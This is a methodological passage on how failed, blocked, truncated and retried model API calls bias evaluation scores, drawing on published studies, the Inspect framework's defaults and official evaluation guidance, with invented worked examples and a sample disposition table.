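If a route drops the token limit from a request, the score can rise because answers are no longer truncated. Liu and colleagues tested this on 100 arithmetic problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Two answers were truncated when the limit was kept, and none when the `@musistudio/llms` route dropped it. Accuracy was 90% with the limit and 91% without it, which is not a detectable difference, but the problems were easy and the limit was generous. On the harder reasoning tests, where truncation lowered scores by several points, two laboratories with the same written settings could get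 quite different scores if only one of them lost the limit.

A lost setting can also hide errors. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejects any request that includes `top_p`, a setting that controls how varied the output is. All ten requests that included it failed with a 400 error, and all ten succeeded after a translator dropped it. The second log contains no errors, even though the model didn't run as the researcher had planned.

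Even when a token limit gets through, it may leave little room for the answer, because hidden reasoning also counts toward it. Across 45 calls to Gemini through an OpenAI-compatible interface, reasoning made up 98% of the output tokens. At that share, a limit of 1,000 tokens leaves about 20 for the answer.

Liu and colleagues found that 127 of 685 translated requests (18.5%) had a silent, avoidable change to the prompt, roles or tools. Including changes to settings such as the token limit raises the count to 176 (25.7%). The test requests deliberately combined many features, so ordinary traffic probably has fewer faults. Among requests recorded from real coding agents, the rate excluding settings was 4 in 98. The researchers' own test program also omitted the output limit at one point, and they withdrew the affected result as evidence against the translator.

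### Blank answers in the LALA benchmark

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 expert-written questions about language and literature. In the first run, which human experts scored, 41 of the 4,012 answers (1.0%) were blank. In a second run, with up to ten rewordings of 222 of the questions, 860 of 36,227 answers (2.4%) failed. The missing answers in both runs scored zero and came from just five models.

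| Model | Blank in first run, of 236 | Failed in second run, of 2,131 | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B Reasoning | 0 | 757 | token identifiers but no readable answer |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6 | 47 | first run: empty replies after three attempts; second run: content filtering every time |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 29 | first run: two empty replies, four without the expected answer field; second run: no explanation for the one question that always failed |
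| GPT-OSS 120B | 7 | 27 | first run: an empty-response error |
| Ministral 3 14B Base | 22 | 0 | blank answers with no explanation |

The records establish the cause of only the 47 Fable failures. Fable's filters are known to block harmless questions about biology, and one of the blocked prompts was an altered passage of Kant that contained the word "genome". It is harder to explain why another was blocked, which asked for an analysis of the nonsense sentence "precutatording aferts can be retrous".

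Foster and colleagues couldn't confirm that the filter had also caused Fable's six blanks in the first run. It very probably caused three of them, because it later blocked every rewording of those questions. It allowed at least one wording of each of the other three questions, so the cause of those blanks is uncertain. This uncertainty hardly affects the ranking. Fable scored 72.3% on the 222 shared questions, full marks on all six would raise that to 75.0%, and the runner-up scored 64.4%.

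The failures of Ministral Reasoning matter much more. They made up 35.5% of its answers in the second run, and how they are handled determines whether it beats the same-sized Ministral Instruct. With failures scored as zero, Reasoning trailed by 8.6 points (19.3% against 27.9%). When Foster and colleagues excluded the failures, along with 23 questions on which every wording had failed, it led by 1.5 points (29.8% against 28.3%).

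Neither comparison is very reliable. The second keeps all of Instruct's answers to the remaining 199 questions, including answers to wordings on which Reasoning failed, and those wordings may have been harder. In the first run, where neither model had any blanks, Reasoning scored 5.2 points lower than Instruct. That run used human scorers and a different temperature, so it can't establish which model is ahead either, but it is a reason to doubt that Reasoning really is.

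The difference in temperature may help explain the failures. Ministral Reasoning ran at temperature 1 in the first run, with no failures, and at 0 in the second. Models are more prone to repeat themselves at temperature 0, so some of these answers may have looped until they reached the token limit. The saved records might be enough to check this, because the model's public vocabulary file can be used to turn token identifiers, the numbers that stand for word fragments, back into text. If the records hold the whole output, the text would show whether the model was looping, was still reasoning, or had written an answer that the software failed to convert.

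The published lists of failed questions show that Gemma left six blank in the first run, five of which are among the 23 that Ministral Reasoning never answered in any wording. If the two sets were unrelated, we would expect them to share less than one question. Three of GPT-OSS's seven blanks are also among those 23. A network fault wouldn't affect the same questions for models from three different companies, so something in the questions probably caused many of these failures. The models may have used up the token limit on long reasoning, which token counts could confirm or rule out.

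Foster and colleagues also rescored the first run using only questions that every model had answered. Removing the 41 blanks this way meant dropping 39 of the 236 questions. On the questions shared by both runs, no model's score changed by more than 1.3 points. They point out that the rule can lower a model's score by discarding its good answers to questions that another model left blank.

### What a log needs to contain

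Most of these causes could have been identified from information that is available when a call is made and is cheap to keep.

| What to save | What it can reveal | Case where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Full request, as sent | settings or messages lost on the way | the missing token limits |
| Raw response, with status code and headers | an empty body, a hidden error message or an unexpected format | Gemma's missing answer field |
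| Stop reason | a filter block, truncation or a normal ending | Fable's first six blanks |
| Token counts for input, reasoning and answer | reasoning that used up the limit, or a limit that was ignored | Ministral Reasoning |
| Model and provider that answered | a fallback model or a different host | GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter |
| Start and end time | outages, rate limits and timeouts | GLM-4.6's rate-limit errors |
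| Every attempt, each with its own response | failures that a later success replaced | Fable's three attempts per question |

The request is the item most likely to be saved in the wrong form. A program usually logs what it passed to the translator, so the log shows the token limit even if the translator then dropped it. Liu and colleagues found the losses by pointing each translator at their own server and recording what arrived. When they recorded one library's requests a step later, their main count rose from 127 to 132. Customers of a hosted gateway can't see the translated request, but token counts can still reveal a dropped limit. A reply of 1,124 tokens to a request with a limit of 100 proves that the limit didn't apply.

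The saved request should include the whole conversation. Pandey and Singh found a fault in which two processes handled the same conversation at once, and the second to finish overwrote what the first had saved. The model then replied to a conversation with earlier turns missing, and every call still returned status 200.

When a request to an Anthropic model fails, the Bifrost gateway by default sends it to a fallback provider and returns the answer in Anthropic's format. Only the headers show that the provider has changed, and they are easy to overlook because most client libraries hide them.

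The fields are most useful in combination. A blank reply whose reasoning tokens equal the limit was truncated. A blank reply with no output tokens and a normal stop reason points to a fault at the provider or a model that ended its turn without writing anything. If many questions fail within the same few minutes, the likely cause is an outage or a rate limit. If one question fails on different days and in several wordings, the cause is probably its content.

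Saving raw responses also lets a researcher change the scoring rule without making new calls. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of how answers change when a provider releases a new model, scores responses in a separate step after collecting them all. Each response goes into one of six categories: correct, wrong, badly formatted, refused, truncated or API error. The study retried calls that returned API errors until they succeeded, so the last category is empty in its final data, and it reports the API error rate separately.

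It is best to investigate the first few blank answers while the study is still running. A provider may replace the model or change its filter within weeks, and repeating the call may then no longer reproduce the failure.

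## How retries change the result, and what the Inspect framework does by default

Researchers usually retry a failed call. If the provider rejected the request because of a rate limit, the model never ran, so the retry produces its first answer and doesn't change the measured rate. If the model refused, ran out of time or wrote something unreadable, it had already begun an answer. Retrying can then change the measured rate, because it samples a new answer only for the calls that failed.

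Some failures are hard to classify, because a dropped connection can lose either the request or the reply. A ten-minute answer is also exposed to network faults for ten times as long as a one-minute answer, so even random faults are more likely to remove long answers than short ones.

### Retrying failed tasks

Suppose an agent (a model that works through a task with tools) has a 40% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and solves 40. The researcher suspects a flaky server and reruns the 60 failures once. The agent solves 24 of them, and the success rate rises to 64%, even if the server was working properly all along. Rerunning all 100 tasks would have given about 40% again, because about 24 of the original 40 successes would have failed the second time.

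The increase is smaller if the tasks differ in difficulty. If the agent always solves 40 of them and never solves the other 60, a retry doesn't change the success rate. In general, the rate after one retry is 1 minus the average of (1 − p)², where p is the agent's chance of solving each task in one attempt. If the average of p is 40%, the rate after one retry is between 40% and 64%.

Success within two attempts, often called pass@2, is a good measure if every model gets two attempts and the result is labeled that way. The 64% is misleading if it is presented as a single-attempt rate or next to the score of a model that got no retries. A researcher can create the same problem without automatic retries by looking for bugs behind every failure, rerunning the suspicious ones and accepting every success.

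### Retrying after a timeout

In the next invented study, half of the model's answers are long. The behaviour of interest appears in 30% of long answers and 10% of short ones, so the true rate is 20%. A timeout stops 60% of the long answers.

| | Long | Short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers begun | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| With the behaviour | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Answers that arrive | 200 | 500 | 700 |
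| With the behaviour | 60 | 50 | 110 |

Dropping the 300 calls that timed out leaves 700 answers, of which 110, or 15.7%, show the behaviour. If the researcher instead resends those 300 calls, the model begins about 150 long answers and 150 short ones, and the timeout stops 90 of the long ones. Of the 210 answers that arrive, 33 show the behaviour, again 15.7%. Every further round has the same mix, so the rate is still 15.7% when all 1,000 calls have a reply.

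Retrying until a reply arrives therefore introduces the same bias as dropping the timeouts, but it is harder to notice because the results file has no gaps. If the researcher gives up after three retries, only about 8 of the 1,000 calls lack an answer. Worst-case bounds calculated from that file are 15.6% to 16.4%, which excludes the true rate, while those from the first attempts are 11% to 41%.

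With a log of the first attempts, the researcher could make a much better estimate. Only long answers time out in this example, so the researcher can add the 300 timeouts to the 200 long answers that arrived. Applying the observed rates of 30% for long answers and 10% for short ones to 500 of each gives the correct 20%. This works only if the long answers that timed out resemble the ones that arrived.

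Retries correct the bias when timeouts depend on the prompt and not on the answer. In the earlier example of long and short documents, resending timed-out calls until every document has an answer gives the true error rate.

### Topping up

Some researchers *top up* their data by resending refused prompts until every prompt has the same number of answers. Suppose a study sends two prompts 100 times each. The model never refuses prompt A and shows the behaviour in 10% of its answers. It refuses prompt B 80% of the time and shows the behaviour in 60% of the answers it does give.

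| Rate | Prompt A | Prompt B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of calls | 10 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 11% |
| Share of pooled answers | 10 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 18.3% |
| After topping up to 100 answers each | 10 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 35% |

A user who sent both prompts equally often would see the behaviour 11% of the time, and 18.3% of answers contain it. The 35% is the average of the two prompts' rates among answers, so prompt B counts for half of the result even though the model rarely answers it. A model that never refused would also have a 35% rate, but only if the missing replies to prompt B would have shown the behaviour as often as the 20 that arrived.

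Topping up also hides changes in the refusal rate. If a new version of the model refused prompt B 95% of the time and otherwise behaved the same, the share of calls with the behaviour would fall from 11% to 6.5%, but the topped-up rate would stay at 35%. The researcher would need about 2,000 calls to prompt B instead of 500, and might notice the change only from the higher bill.

### Two published examples

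*Persona Setting Pitfall* (Dong, Chin and colleagues, 2024) measured how much models agreed with 12 political statements when told to be a Republican, a Democrat or neither. The researchers put each statement to each model 100 times and scored the answers from −3 to +3. The models refused 1 to 2% of the time, and the researchers ran extra prompts to replace the refusals and keep the sample sizes equal.

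Topping up made little difference here. The smallest of GPT-4o's four main effects was a rise in support for Democratic statements, from 2.43 to 2.84, when the model took on a Democratic identity. If 2% of the answers were missing in each condition, and all of them would have been at the extreme least favourable to the finding, the rise would shrink from 0.41 to 0.28. But topping up also added almost no precision, since a standard error based on 98 answers is only 1% larger than one based on 100. Keeping the 98 answers and reporting the two refusals would have been simpler.

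A study of student motivation lost far more. Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, asked five models to each invent 1,000 students and fill in a 44-item questionnaire for every student. The program requested ten students at a time. The output often stopped partway through a student, losing the rest of the batch.

Vogelsmeier and colleagues write that they compiled the dataset "in full through repeated, controlled iterations", but they report that 13.9% of the data was missing for GPT-4o and up to 35.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. The iterations seem to have been successive batches of new students, which limited each failure to one batch but didn't fill the gaps. The researchers used only students with complete answers in their main statistical analyses. They justify this by arguing that the losses depend on an item's position in the questionnaire,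 which they consider unrelated to the answers.

Their own observations cast some doubt on that. They mention that responses often began to drift from the intended direction towards the end of the questionnaire, so an item's position may well be related to its answers. They also describe Llama's gaps as unstructured, although its missing answers rise steadily from 127 on the first item to 230 on the 21st. A long student name and background also take up more tokens, which makes a cut-off more likely. Rerunning the broken batches would have filled the gaps but kept any bias towards short profiles. A better check would be to compare the early answers of students whose records broke off with those of students who finished.

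### Errors in Inspect

UK AISI's Inspect framework can retry a single request, a whole task or an entire evaluation. In Inspect, each task in a dataset is called a *sample*, so a "sample error" affects one task. By default, the framework scores blocked replies. This section describes the settings in version 0.3.287, which UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) dates to 31 October.

Inspect retries each failed request without limit by default, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai* reference page, and UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry* lists no default timeout. This is sensible, because a rate limit then slows the run but doesn't remove an answer. By default, the log keeps the raw requests and responses only for errors and the first few calls to each model. Since early October it has also kept the provider's identifiers for retried requests. Setting `log_model_api=True` keeps every raw call.

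Other errors, such as a crash in the agent's code, stop the run by default. The log then has the status `error` and contains the samples that had already finished. A rate calculated from such a log could be biased, because Inspect runs many samples at once and the quick ones finish first.

UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes the alternatives. `fail_on_error=False` lets the run continue regardless of errors, and `fail_on_error=0.1` tolerates errors in up to 10% of samples. `retry_on_error` reruns a sample that errors, and `score_on_error` scores whatever the agent had done before the error. To see how much these settings matter, suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving the task on each attempt, a 30% chance of giving a wrong answer and a 30% chance of crashing. If the scorer marks a crashed attempt as wrong, the expected results for 100 tasks are as follows.

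| Settings | Score | Errors in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Default | none, because the run stops at the first crash | the crash that stopped the run |
| `fail_on_error=False` | 40 of 70, or 57.1% | 30, without scores |
| The same, with one retry | 52 of 91, or 57.1% | 9 final errors, plus the first error of all 30 retried samples |
| `score_on_error=True` | 40 of 100, or 40% | 30, with scores |
| The same, with one retry | 52 of 100, or 52% | 9 final errors with scores, plus the first error of all 30 |

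If the agent's own mistakes cause the crashes, 40% is the right figure for a user who runs each task once. If an unreliable server causes them at random, the right figure is 57.1%. The 52% figure is the success rate of an agent that gets a second attempt only after a crash, which few studies set out to measure.

UK AISI warns that sample retries can bias results. If a bug affects only certain inputs, the agent gets more attempts at those inputs and so more chances to succeed. The log keeps the original errors in the `error_retries` field, and UK AISI advises checking afterwards that the results of retried samples don't differ significantly from the others.

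That check is worth doing, but it can't detect the bias in the timeout example. The behaviour appeared in 15.7% of the answers that arrived on the first attempt and in 15.7% of those that arrived after a retry, so the two groups match even though both rates are 4.3 points too low. A difference between the groups doesn't prove bias either, because the inputs that cause errors may be harder.

Since the October version, a retried sample resumes from its latest checkpoint if the researcher has turned on checkpoints. This saves money on long tasks. But the new attempt keeps the agent's earlier work, including any mistake that led to the crash, so it is no longer independent of the first.

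### What Inspect counts in the denominator

Inspect scores wrong answers, answers in the wrong format and empty replies as zero and keeps them in the denominator. It leaves out samples for which a grader model returned an unreadable verdict, and samples with an error unless `score_on_error` applies. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with one correct answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1 out of 2, or 50%. Accuracy over all four samples could be as low as 25% or as high as 75%, depending on how the two excluded samples would have scored.

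The log helps researchers distinguish between different causes of a zero score. According to UK AISI, the built-in text scorers record the reason `no_response` for an empty reply, and two of them record `invalid_response_format` when the expected answer pattern is absent. An answer truncated before its final answer letter would also be recorded as `invalid_response_format`, so the researcher needs the stop reason as well to identify the truncation.

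Grading errors can change the answers being graded. If a request to the grader model fails with an API error and `retry_on_error` is on, Inspect can rerun the whole sample, which makes the tested model write a new answer. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are harmful and the grader's API returns an error on half of those. With enough retries, every sample gets a grade, but the measured rate of harmful answers is only 11.1%, because every 100 answers yield grades for 10 harmful and 80 harmless ones. Resending only the grading request would keep the original answer. *Running evaluations*, from the evaluation platform Dreadnode, explains that its retry command leaves out samples whose judge failed because rerunning the agent "would create a different sample".

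Repeated runs of the same sample, which Inspect calls *epochs*, cause the same problem as topping up. By default, Inspect averages each sample's scored epochs first and then averages across samples. The two prompts with 100 calls each would be two samples with 100 epochs each. If the scorer scores refusals as zero, Inspect reports 11%. If it marks them as unscored, Inspect reports 35%, the same rate as topping up, without any extra calls.

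In the second case, the summary also shows two scored samples and no unscored ones, although 80 of the 200 calls produced no score. Inspect counts unscored samples after averaging the epochs, so a sample counts as scored even if only one of its epochs was. The missing scores are still visible in the individual epoch scores.

Inspect can also resend requests blocked by a filter, using a setting that UK AISI documents as `retry_refusals`. The setting doesn't cover refusals in the model's own text. It is off by default in Inspect's ready-made `react` agent, but the ready-made `deepagent` retries a blocked step up to three times by default. If a filter blocked prompt B independently 80% of the time, `deepagent` would get an answer 59% of the time instead of 20%. The behaviour would then appear in about 23% of runs over the two prompts, up from 11%. A comparison of the two agents could therefore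 find a difference in behaviour caused by this default. If the filter always blocks the same text, the retries only add cost.

Turning on `fail_on_refusal` raises an error for each remaining block, which makes blocks easy to count. But those errors follow the ordinary retry rules, so combining this setting with `retry_on_error` resends the prompts that the filter blocked. The setting can also apply to the grader, in which case a blocked grading request makes the tested model answer again.

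### Resuming a run

Inspect's `eval-retry` command resumes an evaluation that stopped. It keeps all finished samples and reruns the rest, so the model doesn't get a second attempt at questions it answered incorrectly. It writes a new log and keeps the old one.

Researchers can run many evaluations together as an *eval set*, which retries a failed evaluation up to ten times by default. According to UK AISI's *Eval Sets*, it also deletes the logs of failed runs once the evaluation succeeds. This reduces clutter but makes it hard to tell how many samples failed at first. The option `--no-retry-cleanup` keeps the logs. With an agent that crashes 30% of the time, ten retries of the unfinished samples would leave a final log with almost no errors and a score of about 57%, the same as dropping the crashes.

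Inspect matches old samples to new ones by an identifier. If a dataset has no identifiers, Inspect numbers the samples in order, so the matching fails if the order changes. Inspect detects its own shuffling and does not reuse the samples in that case. If a researcher shuffles them by some other means, Inspect does not detect it, and some questions could appear twice in the final results and others not at all.

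If the whole program crashes, for example by running out of memory, Inspect can recover finished samples from a separate database for three days. By default, it treats samples that were still running as errors and reruns them on resuming. If the same few samples hang each time, this can repeat forever. The option `--incomplete-action error` records them as final errors instead. If no other samples are missing, the log then gets the status `success`, even though the score leaves out the samples that hung. These are unlikely to be a random selection, so the errors still need to be counted even when the status is `success`. Setting `--incomplete-max` stops Inspect from finalising a log in this way if too many samples were still running, as they would be in an outage.

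### Limits on time and tokens

A time limit on a single request and a time limit on a whole task have opposite effects in Inspect. If an answer exceeds `attempt_timeout`, Inspect abandons it and sends the request again, as in the timeout example. If a task exceeds `time_limit`, Inspect ends it and scores whatever the model has produced. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* notes that this score is almost always "incorrect". If two researchers both report a ten-minute timeout, one may therefore have excluded slow answers while the other counted them as failures.

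| Setting | What happens at the limit | In the denominator | In the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| `attempt_timeout` | Inspect abandons the request and repeats it | only the answer that arrives | identifiers of retried requests |
| `max_tokens` | the provider truncates one reply | yes | stop reason |
| `time_limit`, `working_limit` | Inspect ends the task | yes, usually as wrong | the task and its score |
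| `token_limit` | Inspect ends the task | yes, usually as wrong | tokens used and number of model calls |

`stream_idle_timeout` is safer than `attempt_timeout` for catching stalled connections. It abandons a streamed reply only after a period with no data, so it doesn't cut off a long answer that is still arriving. A model that reasons for several minutes without sending anything could still trigger it.

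`time_limit` measures clock time, which includes time spent waiting for rate limits. With a 15-minute limit, a task that takes 12 minutes of work succeeds if the agent doesn't have to wait, but fails if it waits five minutes for the provider. The score then partly measures how busy the provider was, which could easily distort a comparison of the same open-weight model on several hosts.

`working_limit` excludes time spent on failed requests, pauses before retries and waits for shared resources. It is the better choice for comparing models, though it isn't exact. For some providers, including Azure AI and Amazon SageMaker, Inspect can't separate a successful request from retries inside the provider's own software, so those retries count as working time. UK AISI recommends adding a `time_limit` as a backstop, because background work during a wait may not count.

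Inspect also changed the calculation in October. It now counts work that one part of an agent does while another part is waiting, and it subtracts overlapping waits only once. An agent that runs several tasks at once will therefore reach the same `working_limit` sooner than before. For such agents, scores from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable, even with identical settings.

`max_tokens` caps one reply, while `token_limit` applies to the whole task and by default includes the input, which the agent sends again with every call. If a conversation grows by 10,000 tokens per call, the input adds up to 450,000 tokens after nine calls and 550,000 after ten. A limit of 500,000 ends the task at about the tenth call, when the conversation is only 100,000 tokens long. A limit written as `output:500k` counts only the tokens the model generates, including its reasoning, so long files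 that the agent reads don't count toward it.

A spending limit can also either score an unfinished task or leave it unscored. Inspect's `cost_limit` applies to each task, and Inspect scores a task that reaches it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has its own software for running Inspect, and its *Eval Set Config Reference* describes a `spend_cap` for the whole set of evaluations. When total spending reaches the cap, the software cancels unfinished tasks without scoring them, although the researcher can raise the cap and resume. The unfinished tasks will tend to be the long ones, so a score calculated at that point mostly reflects the tasks that finished quickly.

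## How to report failed calls, and what official guidance asks

Readers can't judge a measured rate unless they know how many calls failed, why, and what the researcher did about them. A good log contains all of this, but few readers will open it, so the paper has to report the main figures. Governments have begun to publish guidance on evaluating models, but it only partly covers failed calls. Medicine and opinion research have much older conventions for people who drop out of a trial or don't answer the phone.

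### Guidance from NIST and the International Network

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide, AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on 30 January 2026. NIST calls the practices preliminary and voluntary, and asked for comments by 31 March. In early December, NIST's list of updates showed no final version, but it didn't clearly show the draft either, so this is weak evidence that no final version exists.

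Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST's draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark measured. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the numbered practices and gives more detail on errors and logs. Evaluators should document their settings, check for common bugs and consider reporting results for each test item as well as averages. NIST also lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

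Item-level results let a reader rescore missing answers, but only if the file marks them as missing. If the file records a blocked reply as an ordinary zero, the reader can't distinguish it from a wrong answer, and the file is no more useful for rescoring than the average. Confidence intervals don't help either, because they cover sampling error but not bias from missing answers.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to add reliability tests, in which evaluators run each task several times and deliberately introduce API errors and timeouts. These faults are part of the experiment, which measures how well the agent recovers, so dropping the affected runs would remove the data the test is meant to collect.

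The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives more detailed advice in *Best Practice*, published in July 2026. The document builds on the NIST draft and is aimed at outside organisations that run existing capability tests.

| Subject | What evaluators should do | What the guidance leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | use a framework that handles them, sort failures into categories, consider rerunning the affected parts | how many retries to allow and which result to keep |
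| Refusals | read transcripts, search for refusal phrases, check automated scanners against human labels | whether a refusal is wrong, missing or a separate outcome |
| Filters | record whether safeguards are on and justify the choice | how to score a blocked answer |
| Limits | report reasoning effort and sampling settings | token limits and timeouts |
| Exclusions | state which aspects of the subject the test leaves out | which calls belong in the denominator |
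| Logs | keep full logs for the tested model and the judge, with model version, provider and settings | which of them to publish |

An evaluator could follow all of this advice and still report either of the two Vals AI scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, which are almost 38 points apart. The advice to use a framework such as Inspect is sensible, but it leaves the framework's default to decide how blocked replies are scored, and Inspect usually gives them a zero. The advice on reruns doesn't mention that rerunning only some calls gives those calls an extra chance to succeed.

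The International Network defines refusals as cases where a model declines "due to safeguards". A refusal rate based on this definition combines filter blocks with refusals in the model's own text.

The guidance also allows evaluators to reword prompts to reduce refusals, as long as they do this on separate data and document each change. This is reasonable when testing what a model can do, but when testing how often it refuses, rewording would change the quantity being measured. The Network excludes refusal tests and other studies of how models tend to behave from its guidance, so researchers have the least official help in the studies where missing answers are hardest to interpret.

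Its closest principle to a rule on missing answers is that scoring should always be comparable between models. This requires using the same rule for every model, but that alone isn't enough. Lee and Kang applied one exclusion rule to all their models, and it removed far more of Gemini's answers than GPT-4o's.

### Settings missing from published results

Published results often omit basic settings needed to reproduce them, such as the temperature, prompt template and token limit. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool that gathers results from leaderboards, papers and company reports into standard records. In June it covered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one such setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside organisation had reported the same result, the outside organisations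 had filled in 16.6% of the fields for these settings and the developers none.

The token limit is useful to record, but readers also need the truncation rate, which differed greatly between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6 Luna at the same limit.

Readers can seldom check a score against another source, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. Different rules for failed calls may explain some of these gaps, though settings and prompts could explain them equally well. Reuel and colleagues file every score under a benchmark, a subset and a metric. The scoring rule belongs in the metric, and a label such as "Accuracy, blocked answers scored as wrong" would prevent some false comparisons.

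### Conventions from trials and surveys

Most leading medical journals ask that reports of randomised trials follow CONSORT, a standard first published in 1996 and most recently revised in 2025. Its flow diagram shows how many participants in each group left at each step, from assignment through treatment and follow-up to analysis, and why. If a trial assigns 200 people to a drug and analyses 170, the diagram might show that 18 moved away and 12 stopped because of side effects.

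CONSORT also requires authors to state who is in each analysis and in which group. The main result usually comes from an *intention-to-treat analysis*, which keeps all participants in the group they were assigned to, even if they never took the drug. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, and excluding people afterwards can undo that. People who stop taking a drug are often those it suits least, so leaving them out would make the drug look better than it is.

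For model calls, the same principle keeps every call in its assigned condition, even if a fallback model wrote the reply or a translator dropped a setting. The analysis then estimates the effect of choosing that service, which is what a customer usually wants to know. But intention-to-treat analysis doesn't fill in missing outcomes. A patient who stops taking the drug can still come to the final check-up and provide a result. A call that timed out has no result, whichever group it is counted in, so the researcher still has to make an assumption about it. CONSORT therefore has a separate item on handling missing data.

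Survey researchers have a more detailed system for classifying failures. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) publishes standard codes for the outcome of every case in a sample. The codes fall into four groups: interviews, eligible people who gave no interview, cases of unknown eligibility and ineligible cases. AAPOR also defines six numbered response rates, so that readers know which one a survey used.

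A report needs to state which numbered response rate it uses because the rates can differ widely. Suppose interviewers for a telephone survey call 1,000 numbers. They complete 400 interviews, partly complete 50 more and fail to interview 250 eligible people. Another 200 numbers are never answered, so the interviewers can't tell whether they belong to eligible households, and the remaining 100 belong to businesses. Response Rate 1 divides the complete interviews by all the numbers except the businesses, which gives 400 out of 900, or 44.4%. Response Rate 6 counts the partial interviews as responses and also excludes the unanswered numbers, which gives 450 out of 700, or 64.3%.

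Papers on language models would benefit from a similar system, because "accuracy" can be defined in at least as many ways as "response rate". The codes need some changes, since eligibility is rarely unknown when the researcher wrote every prompt. Some cases are still ineligible, such as the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues originally counted as failures.

AAPOR's distinction between temporary and final codes applies directly to failed API calls. "Nobody at home" is temporary as long as the interviewer plans to call back, and a rate-limit error is temporary until the program runs out of retries. Only the final code goes into the response rate, but the survey team keeps a record of the earlier attempts.

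The main difference is that an interviewer who reaches someone on the third try gets that person's missing answer, whereas a researcher who resends a prompt after a timeout gets a new sample. This is why retries left the bias unchanged in the earlier timeout example.

In other ways, models are much easier to study than people. Earlier requests don't affect a model's later replies, and it can receive both versions of every prompt. Researchers can also raise the token limit or try another host to find out what the missing replies would have looked like. In a trial, researchers often get only one chance with each participant, so those who work with models have less excuse for leaving a large loss of data unexplained.

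### A disposition table for an invented experiment

A *disposition table* counts every planned call under its final outcome. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model agrees with false medical claims more often when the user says they are a doctor. The researcher writes 2,000 false claims and randomly assigns each to either a plain condition, where the user just states the claim, or a doctor condition, where the user first mentions being a doctor.

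The target quantity is the share of claims that the model would agree with if nothing outside the model stopped its reply. A refusal therefore counts as a reply that doesn't agree with the claim, while a filter block counts as a missing answer. The program resends a request only if the provider rejected it before the model ran, up to three times.

| Final outcome | Plain, first attempt | Plain, after retries | Plain, total | Doctor, first attempt | Doctor, after retries | Doctor, total |
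|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the claim | 141 | 9 | 150 | 217 | 13 | 230 |
| Answered without agreeing | 737 | 43 | 780 | 599 | 36 | 635 |
| Refusal | 38 | 2 | 40 | 52 | 3 | 55 |
| Filter block | 9 | 1 | 10 | 45 | 3 | 48 |
| Truncation | 10 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| Timeout or lost connection | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Unreadable reply | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Rejected on all four attempts | – | 5 | 5 | – | 7 | 7 |
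| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 | 936 | 64 | 1,000 |

Each call needs exactly one final category, so the researcher has to decide how to classify calls that fit two. Here, a truncated reply that has already given a verdict on the claim counts as an answer, and the truncation row includes only truncated replies without a verdict. The program sent 2,187 requests for the 2,000 planned calls, including 89 retries in the plain condition and 98 in the doctor condition.

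The table shows that the provider initially rejected about 6% of requests in both conditions, as you would expect from rate limits. But the filter blocked 48 replies in the doctor condition and only 10 in the plain one. Mentioning a doctor seems to affect the filter as well as the model, so the blocked replies can't be treated as random losses. In total, 30 plain calls and 80 doctor calls have no usable reply.

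| Analysis | Plain | Doctor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-case | 150 of 970, or 15.5% | 230 of 920, or 25.0% | 9.5 points |
| Missing-as-failure | 150 of 1,000, or 15.0% | 230 of 1,000, or 23.0% | 8.0 points |
| Worst-case bounds | 15.0% to 18.0% | 23.0% to 31.0% | 5.0 to 16.0 points |

The difference is at its lower bound if the model would have agreed in all 30 missing plain calls and in none of the 80 missing doctor calls. Compared with the complete-case result, the plain calls lower the difference by 2.5 points and the doctor calls by 2.0. The plain calls have the larger effect because most plain replies don't agree with the claim, so assuming agreement is a bigger change. If the direction of the effect were in doubt, the plain replies would be worth recovering first, even though there are fewer of them. The doctor replies matter more for estimating the size of the effect,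 since they could raise the difference by 6 points.

A paper could report the result like this:

> Among calls with a usable reply, the model agreed with 25.0% of false claims in the doctor condition and 15.5% in the plain condition, a difference of 9.5 points (95% interval 5.9 to 13.1). We have no usable reply for 80 doctor calls and 30 plain calls; filters blocked 58 of these 110. Whatever the missing replies would have been, the difference in this sample lies between 5.0 and 16.0 points.

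Adding sampling error to the bounds gives a range of about 1.5 to 19.6 points, so the direction of the effect holds but its size is quite uncertain. Weighting by topic or length is unlikely to help, because the filter seems to react to the user's wording.

### Rules to fix before the run

The researcher in this example could have got a larger effect by also dropping the refusals. The rates would then be 16.1% and 26.6%, a difference of 10.5 points, compared with 8.0 points under missing-as-failure scoring. Someone could defend either figure in a paper, so the researcher should choose the rule before seeing the results.

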